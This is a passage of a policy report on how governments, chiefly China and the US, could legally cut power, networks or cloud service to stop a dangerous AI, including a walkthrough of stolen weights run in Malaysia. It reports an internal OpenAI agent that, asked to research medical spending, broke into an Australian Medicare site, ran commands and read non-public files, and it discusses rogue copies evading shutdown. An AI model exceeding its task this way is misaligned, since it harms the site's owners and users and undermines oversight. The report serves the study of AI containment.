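| Emergency Response Law, article 74: control electricity, fuel and water in a set area | A public-security incident | The government handling it | Firms in the area, including utilities |
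| Work Safety Law, article 70: stop a firm's electricity | A firm with a serious accident hazard defies an order to halt | Head of the safety regulator | The electricity supplier |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law: control telecommunications, networks and energy | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | NPC Standing Committee, or the State Council and the military command if the threat is direct and urgent | Firms in the mobilised area |
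| Generative AI measures, article 20: block a foreign service | A service from abroad breaks Chinese rules | The national internet regulator | Bodies able to block it |
| Generative AI measures, article 21: suspend a service | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | The responsible regulator | The service's provider |

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and amendments to it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to NPC Observer's page *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amendments renumbered the articles, so older commentary refers to the network power as article 58. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article allows "temporary measures" in "specified regions" and sets no maximum duration. It is better suited to cutting off a city than a single customer, although officials could presumably treat a single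 industrial park as a region.

Article 57 more precisely requires network operators to take whatever technical or other measures are necessary to stop harm from spreading once an incident occurs. The law defines operators broadly enough to include carriers, cloud companies and probably colocation firms. Disconnecting a rented server would be an ordinary way to comply. Under article 58, provincial or national officials can also summon the head of an operator whose network poses a significant risk and require changes before an incident occurs.

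Hosts have their own reason to act, because Article 29 forbids anyone to give technical support to people they know are endangering cybersecurity. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000), even if its conduct is not a crime. In Case B, where an agent runs on rented capacity, the host would know this once the police called.

The amended law also covers AI, in article 20. The article supports research and the building of computing capacity, and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives no one the power to halt an AI system.

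### Emergencies, accidents and war

If a cyber incident grows into a wider emergency, the Cybersecurity Law refers officials to the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024. Lexis China's English version, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm. An AI agent breaking into hospital computer systems would easily qualify.

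Officials would then have to decide what kind of emergency it was. An attack that nobody intended looks more like an accident, while an extortion scheme looks more like a public-security incident. According to the Chinese text that the Fujian government publishes, article 73 lets officials ban the use of equipment and stop business activity that could make an accident worse. In a public-security incident, article 74 lets them control the electricity supply in a particular area. Neither power requires an electricity shortage, whereas that requirement is the main obstacle to using section 202(c) in the United States. Officials do not need a court to approve how they classify the emergency, so uncertainty about the classification would be unlikely to delay them.

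The government of the county where an emergency occurs must respond immediately and report to the level above, which takes over if the county cannot cope. A county could therefore have a data centre disconnected without waiting for the central government. Firms must obey, and those that refuse face an order to comply, then administrative penalties if the consequences are serious, and criminal charges if they commit an offence.

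The law requires measures to be proportionate. Officials must choose the option that least harms people's rights, and they must lift the measures once the danger is under control. Owners are entitled to fair compensation for requisitioned property. A company can sue over an administrative order, but the order normally stays in force during the lawsuit, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. These limits would protect a developer much less than an American injunction would.

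If existing measures are inadequate, the State Council or the NPC Standing Committee can declare a state of emergency under article 103. The Standing Committee can then prescribe extraordinary measures that no statute yet contains, so it could in principle create an AI shutdown power during the emergency.

The Work Safety Law comes closest to an express power to cut off a defiant company's electricity. If a firm with a serious hazard ignores an order to stop work and an accident is a real danger, the safety regulator can tell the electricity supplier to stop supplying the firm. The regulator must normally give the firm 24 hours' notice but can skip this in an emergency. This procedure fits Case A, in which a developer refuses to stop, better than any American electricity law does. However, the law covers workplace accidents such as fires and explosions. A regulator might legitimately use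 it against a data centre with dangerous batteries, but a model that helps users rob banks is a different kind of hazard.

Defence mobilisation is the broadest power and the hardest to justify. The 2010 mobilisation law lets the government take control of telecommunications, information networks and energy supply, and requisition civilian property. These powers would be appropriate if a foreign military's AI attacked Chinese power stations, but mobilising a province over one company's chatbot would be disproportionate and would alarm neighbouring governments.

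### Rules written for AI

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Under article 21, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), regulators first warn a provider or order it to correct a breach. They order a suspension of service if the provider refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious. The consulting firm PwC explains in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) that the final text dropped the draft's provisions for fines and termination of service.

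A developer could obey a suspension and keep using the model internally, because the measures exclude AI that a company has not offered to the public. Providers must suspend or cut off users who do something illegal, which could help in Case B if the agent depends on a Chinese company's hosted model. Under Article 20, when a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, notifies the bodies that can take technical measures against it. Blocking a service this way keeps Chinese users out but leaves the model running abroad.

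Five agencies issued further measures on human-like AI in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures cover only services offered to the public that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. That includes a companion chatbot but not a hacking agent. The provisions on halting, Articles 24 and 30, apply to the service and not the machines it runs on. Before the measures took effect on July 15, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents.

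### What the emergency plans say

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for, but it doesn't set out a procedure for halting an AI system. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. This could involve officials sooner, provided the operator has noticed the problem.

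The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, goes further by treating loss of human control as a risk and recommending circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. But the framework is advisory, and it covers what developers and users should build, not when a carrier or utility should cut off a customer. The AI ethics measures of March 2026 that Latham & Watkins describe are even less useful in an emergency, because they rely on ethics committees and expert reviews.

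### State ownership

The central government owns State Grid, which supplies electricity to more than 1.1 billion people. Another state company, China Southern Power Grid, serves five southern provinces and regions. The three largest telecommunications carriers, which also sell cloud computing, are state companies too. The Party selects the heads of these companies and can move them to other posts.

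The Chinese state owns State Grid, so it might tell a manager to disconnect a customer as a matter of internal management, either as the owner or through the Party. In the United States, a utility's lawyers would ask which statute authorised such an order. China's Electricity Law generally requires suppliers to keep serving customers when the grid is working normally, so the customer could complain that the cut was unlawful, but it might have no written government order to challenge.

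Officials already direct the electricity supply closely through routine power rationing. Under the Fushun government's *抚顺市2024年有序用电方案* (2024), the north-eastern city would protect households and users important to national security, and limit energy-intensive and polluting users first. Officials elsewhere could put a data centre among the first users to be limited, at least during a shortage.

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run large clouds and are not state companies in the same sense, so the government would more often approach them as a regulator. It could still ask the state carriers to disconnect these three companies' buildings.

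### The power cuts to cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines continuously to earn new coins, which takes a great deal of electricity. In early 2021 China hosted nearly half of the world's mining. On May 21 a State Council committee called for a crackdown, mainly on financial grounds, and several provinces acted over the following weeks. On June 9 an industrial zone in Xinjiang told its Bitcoin mines to shut down by 2 p.m. that day.

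Sichuan issued the best-known order on Friday, June 18. The province's planning and energy authorities told electricity companies to find and shut down 26 suspected mining projects by Sunday, June 20. Many mines shut down that weekend. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July, reflecting closures in Sichuan and other provinces.

These cuts are the best evidence that China can switch off computing on a large scale. The order went to the suppliers, so it didn't depend on the miners' cooperation, and it took two days. The government also acted before it had finished writing the rules, since national regulators did not add mining to the list of industries to be eliminated until about the end of the year.

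The effect on mining overall was temporary. Many owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, Russia or the United States, and by around the new year the network had regained its earlier computing power. Other miners stayed in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations, put China's share at zero in July and August 2021 but at about 22 per cent from September to January. The size of the jump suggests that many miners had kept working behind foreign addresses during the summer. Some spread their machines over several sites or connected them directly to small hydroelectric dams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was again about 14 per cent.

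A large training cluster would be harder to move than a container of mining machines, but a copy of a finished model can leave the country over the internet in hours. Mining is also easier to find than the agent in Case B, because each mining site draws a lot of power around the clock, while the agent might use only a few servers in a building full of legitimate customers.

### The Xinjiang internet shutdown

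Deadly ethnic violence broke out in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, on July 5, 2009. The authorities cut internet access within about a day, and the city's Party secretary said publicly that they had done so to stop the unrest from spreading. They soon extended the shutdown to all of Xinjiang, home to more than 20 million people, and blocked text messages and international calls.

Officials restored service in steps, allowing access to two state news sites in late December, then text messages and a few more sites in the following weeks. Full access returned on May 14, 2010, about ten months after the shutdown began. During the shutdown, some businesses sent staff to neighbouring Gansu to answer email.

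The Cybersecurity Law did not exist then, so its network power was not the basis for the shutdown. The episode shows that the government can disconnect a very large area quickly and keep it disconnected despite serious harm to people who have done nothing wrong. It is less useful as a precedent for stopping an AI, because computers inside Xinjiang could still reach one another, which kept some local websites available throughout. An AI there could continue attacking any local hospital on the same network.

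### Could China act fastest?

Suppose the developer in Case A were in Hangzhou and refused to withdraw a model that was helping users break into banks. The regulator could suspend its public service, and the state carriers and State Grid could disconnect the building the same day. Backup generators would keep the machines running, but police could enter the site and turn the machines off without the legal fight that would follow in Virginia. Once officials agreed to act, little seems likely to delay them for long.

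Local governments might be slow to agree to a cutoff, because they compete for investment and tax revenue. Some officials went to great lengths to protect cryptocurrency mining. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had officials falsify statistics to hide this. A city that has spent heavily on an AI data centre might also be slow to report trouble. Such delays are most likely in the first hours, before Beijing knows about the problem. After that, Xiao's sentence gives local officials a strong reason to obey.

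Concealment is a more lasting obstacle, because the government could disconnect every site it knew about and still miss machines running on private power or registered under a false customer name. After more than four years of trying, it had not eliminated even cryptocurrency mining.

The central government itself could hesitate to cut off AI because public institutions depend on it. In 2025 local governments and hospitals across China began using DeepSeek's models, and the State Council set a target of 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and similar applications by 2027. A sudden cut could disable the offices responsible for managing the emergency. Many of these institutions run their own copies of the models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Suspending the company's service would not disrupt those institutions, but it would leave any dangerous copies running. Abrupt power cuts can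 also injure people. In September 2021, during power rationing, a cut stopped the ventilation at a foundry in Liaoning, and 23 workers went to hospital with gas poisoning.

Beijing loses most of this advantage outside China. Alibaba and other Chinese companies run cloud data centres in places such as Singapore and Germany. Chinese police cannot enter these sites, and foreign utilities supply their power. Beijing could tell the parent company to close an account from its headquarters, which might take minutes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) that the amendments expanded enforcement against activities abroad that endanger China's cybersecurity. But if the machines belonged to a foreign company that ignored Beijing, Chinese officials would have to ask the host government for help.

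If the stolen weights in Case C are running in China, the American government has the same problem. Chinese officials could have the site disconnected that day, but Washington would have to persuade them, perhaps through the AI-incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Beijing might see the copy as a valuable asset and use its anti-sanctions rules to protect the firm running it.

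## Orders that cross borders

A government can make laws for people and machines abroad, but it normally needs the other country's consent to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927, holding that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad but may not exercise power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. American officials may fine a Malaysian company for breaking US export law, but they may not send marshals into its data centre in Malaysia without that country's consent.

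US authorities can put pressure on people and property within their reach. This can work against a foreign site that has an American parent company, has American staff, uses American technology, or needs dollars or American customers.

### An American parent company

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run data centres in many countries. An engineer in Seattle can normally suspend an account in Frankfurt as easily as one in Ohio. If a US order requires the parent company to suspend the Frankfurt account, the machines stop without any American official acting in Germany.

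Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. The Cuba and Iran programmes bind those subsidiaries too. The exemption matters less for cloud computing than for manufacturing, because officials can order the American parent to act, and the parent has its own access to the machines. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

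A host country can resist a foreign government's order. In 1965 the US Treasury told the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract for trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the judge appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the contract. A court could do the same with a cloud company's local subsidiary, but the administrator would need technical control of the machines, which the parent might refuse to hand over.

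The link is much weaker in China, where Chinese companies operate the local versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

### American staff

US law also applies to Americans who work abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the support Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China, even if they worked for foreign companies. Within days ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

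That worked because few people can maintain those machines. Running a data centre takes more common skills, so its owner could quickly replace an American technician. The restriction also only required people to stop working, whereas an American administrator told by US officials to shut down his foreign employer's servers might commit a crime under local law by obeying.

### American technology

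The foreign direct product rule already let the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control most advanced chips made abroad, but in practice it could stop only new deliveries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to also stop restricted customers from renting, in third countries, the computing power they are not allowed to import (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

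Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share workloads count together towards the threshold.

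The rule matters for cut-off orders because it still applies after chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs BIS's permission to start providing this much computing to such a company, even on chips it has already installed. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can therefore make it unlawful to keep serving a Chinese customer on American chips in, say, Brazil.

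The chips would still work, though, and the operator decides whether to obey. The threshold is far too high to cover a single dangerous copy. DeepSeek's R1, a large model whose weights anyone can download, can run on one server with eight H200 chips. The rule also does not apply to a thief with no connection to the listed countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, except for qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent. Data-centre owners in those countries who expect to expand have a new reason to stay on good terms with the American government.

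### Dollars and markets

Most large dollar payments pass through American banks, even when both parties are foreign. BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving dollars for sanctioned customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. A data-centre company that borrows in dollars would take a US threat seriously, and its bank might take it even more seriously.

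The threat of losing suppliers can be just as strong. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE. ZTE stopped its main operations within about a month, and the department lifted the ban in July after the company paid a $1 billion fine and agreed to replace its leadership. Huawei, a larger Chinese company, survived similar restrictions by finding other suppliers and building up its own.

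Washington can also put pressure on foreign governments. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. This might persuade a small country that exports a lot to the United States, but probably not quickly enough to help during an attack.

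The table compares the four links for three kinds of site.

| Link | US company's cloud region abroad | Foreign-owned data centre with American chips | Chinese-owned data centre in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Strong, if headquarters controls the machines | None | None |
| Staff | Weak, and rarely needed | Weak | Very weak |
| Technology | Strong, but slower than an order to the parent | Strong over new chips, limited over installed ones | Weak, since its best chips already face US controls |
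| Dollars and markets | Strong | Strong for a commercial operator, weak for a criminal one | Moderate for a large exporter, weak for a firm the state protects |

### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking law forbids firms to obey certain foreign orders or sanctions. The EU's version, Regulation 2271/96, covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. As revised in 2018, the annex lists US measures on Cuba and Iran. European companies need the Commission's permission to comply with these measures, and they can sue for losses the measures cause. The regulation does not cover US export controls on chips or a new sanctions order about an AI, though the Commission could add such measures to the annex.

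In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's German branch in November 2018, soon after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. The carrier's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a customer can challenge such a cancellation. If the evidence suggests that the carrier was obeying a listed US law, the carrier has to prove that it had another reason. But national judges must also consider whether keeping the customer would cause the carrier disproportionate losses.

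China's laws are broader. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue. In April 2026 the State Council supplemented the earlier laws with regulations against what it calls improper foreign jurisdiction, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*. Once officials identify a foreign measure as improper, nobody may help implement it. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, officials can put foreign firms that promote or implement such a measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their property in China and bar them from trade. They can also order a particular company not to comply with the measure.

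On May 2, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry used the country's older blocking rules to forbid Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five refineries that Washington accused of trading in Iranian oil. The United States had imposed those sanctions from 2025 onwards, so a blocking order may not come on the same day as a US order, but companies know it can follow. An American cloud provider with staff and property in China would have to consider the risk to them before closing a Chinese company's account in Singapore.

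Beijing does not object to extraterritorial law in general. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) points out that the April regulations expressly affirm China's own jurisdiction abroad.

### Contracts that promise sovereign control

In April 2025 Microsoft said it would contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would put this promise in its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with staff in the EU and systems meant to work even without a connection to the rest of the company.

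A company that promises to challenge an order in court may still obey the order if it loses. Amazon owns its European cloud, so a US judge could still give Amazon orders about it. Putting another company in charge of the machines does more to weaken American control. In France, Orange and Capgemini own a company called Bleu that offers Microsoft's cloud software from its own data centres. If only Bleu's staff can administer the servers, an order to Microsoft may stop updates but leave the AI running.

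A European ministry that fears losing its email in a trade dispute has good reason to want these protections, but they would equally delay a justified order against a customer running a dangerous agent on the same cloud.

### Nexperia

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency supply law, against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance shortcomings and a risk that Nexperia's products would be unavailable in an emergency. The order let Karremans block company decisions while normal production continued. It came amid American pressure, as the United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List in 2024 and extended the list's export restrictions to subsidiaries like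 Nexperia in September 2025 (Associated Press, 2025).

The Dutch order took effect at Nexperia's headquarters but did not give the minister control of production in China. Nexperia's European factories make only semi-finished chips, which mostly go to China to be finished, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). By mid-October China had banned exports from Nexperia's factory there. Carmakers use these chips in large numbers and feared major consequences, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

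China eased the ban in early November, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension a constructive step after China's measures to restore supplies. A separate ruling, which the Amsterdam company court issued the day after Karremans first intervened, continued to limit the Chinese owner's influence.

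Karremans suspended the order after seven weeks, even though he had a valid statute and jurisdiction over the company. A country that tried to cut off a Chinese company's AI might face similar retaliation involving goods unrelated to AI.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs an oil refinery in India, and its largest shareholder is the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, in a new round of measures against Russia. Later that month Microsoft cut off the refiner's email, its Teams messaging service and other products, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

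Neither India nor the United States had imposed the EU sanctions, as Nayara argued when it asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order restoring its Microsoft services, according to Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*. The sanctions do bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, so the company had some reason to be cautious. But the EU's decision disrupted an Indian company's office systems through its American supplier.

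The court told Microsoft on July 28 to respond. Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition, with permission to return if the problem recurred, as Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reported. The judge never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although Nayara announced that the court had decided the case in its favour.

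In this case, Microsoft cut off a customer in another country without any order from its own government, which is encouraging for a government that wants a cut-off. But two days of litigation in the customer's country were enough to restore the service. A company accused of running a dangerous AI could file a similar petition wherever its cloud provider has a local subsidiary.

### Asking another government

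If none of the four links works, a government has to ask the other country for help. The formal method in criminal cases is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry asks another's to collect evidence or freeze property under a treaty. The request then passes to local prosecutors and often a judge. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights body with 46 member states, found in 2014 that responses commonly took 6 to 24 months.

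Officials who receive a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty can act much faster in an emergency, but these treaties generally let them refuse if complying would harm their country's security or other essential interests. Many also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Seizing a server as evidence would stop the AI running on it, so a request can lead to a cut-off even though the treaties weren't designed for that.

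Cybercrime contact points are quicker than formal requests. About 80 countries, not including China, belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which requires each to have an office that answers requests at any hour. Through these offices, one country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while a full request follows. The convention does not require the other country to disconnect a machine, but police there may have powers to act under local law, and a call about an attack on hospitals, for example, would reach them months before a formal request.

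The United States and China agreed on a separate arrangement in September 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term). China's statement used almost the same words but called them AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also set up a dialogue, which was due to meet by November.

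The US-China AI incident channel is for warnings, and neither government promised to shut anything down. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other. He thought these would likely include an agent breaking into websites in either country.

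Earlier talks with China show how a request might go wrong. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

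They may be less dismissive now. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. A US request to switch off a Chinese data centre would arrive during that dispute.

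### How late a warning can come

A government cannot ask for help with an incident it does not know about. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It found a way to run commands on the server, and it read non-public files and wrote a small test file.

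Documents released to Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, give the rest of the timeline:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past agent runs.
- On September 10, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site.
- On September 11, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check.
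- On September 15, they confirmed the flaw and took the site offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI's email came about 12 weeks after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

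Australia's critical-infrastructure law lets ministers direct companies during a serious cyber incident, but by September the agent had finished its work and there was nothing left to disconnect. The incident was fairly minor, and a more harmful one would probably attract attention sooner, unless the agent concealed it. But better detection would not have prevented the delay of roughly a month after OpenAI had recorded the breach, or a further nine days inside the Australian government.

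### Case C, order by order

Suppose someone has stolen the weights of an American company's AI model and is running a copy on 200 Nvidia chips in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry. A Malaysian company owns the building and rents the machines to a customer who gave a false name. The copy is breaking into American hospitals' computer systems. Cutting it off completely would require the following steps.

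| Step | Who can order it | Who must act | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the machines | US courts and agencies for American records; Malaysian authorities for local ones | Network firms, chip sellers, the data centre | The AI keeps running |
| 2. Stop new chips and parts | BIS | Nvidia and other suppliers | Installed chips keep working |
| 3. Cut off money and American services | The president and the Treasury | US banks and companies | The operator can use other currencies and suppliers |
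| 4. Switch off the rented machines | Malaysian police or a Malaysian court | The data-centre company | Copies elsewhere |
| 5. Cut the network or power, if the company refuses | Malaysian authorities | Carriers and the utility | Backup power, if they cut only the electricity |
| 6. Seize the machines and delete the weights | Malaysian police, probably with a court order | The police themselves | Copies elsewhere |
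| 7. Repeat for each other copy | The government of each country involved | Local firms | Any copy nobody has found |

The US government can issue its own orders in the first three steps within a day or so if officials already know the data centre's address. Finding that address might take the longest. American investigators could trace the attack traffic to an internet address, but only a Malaysian company may know which building and customer it belongs to. Finding the building should become somewhat easier, since Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

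Step 4 is the first point where the US government cannot compel the next step. No American statute lets an official order Malaysian police to act, and the two countries' legal-assistance treaty lets Malaysia refuse requests. The November chip rule does not help, because 200 chips are well below its threshold and nobody knows of a Chinese customer. The Treasury could threaten to sanction the data-centre company, and BIS could threaten its future chip supply. Those threats might well work within hours on a commercial operator that did not know what its customer was doing, but its compliance would be legally voluntary.

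Malaysia can compel actions that the United States cannot, so a phone call between the two governments may achieve more than any American order. Malaysian officials would want evidence that these are the right machines. They would also have less reason to hurry if the agent had attacked only American hospitals and not Malaysian ones.

If an American company owned and controlled the cloud region, the US government could order the parent company to carry out step 4 itself. The government would reach the limit of its power only later. A local judge might order the company to restore the account, as Nayara asked the Delhi court to do, or the thief might already have copied the weights to another provider's machines.

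The same break comes at step 4 for a Chinese-owned data centre in China, but American threats would be much weaker there, and Beijing could forbid the operator to give in. If Chinese officials preferred to keep the copy running, no court or international body could make them switch it off. The US government would then be left with diplomacy, or with covert or military action, rather than an order to an infrastructure firm.
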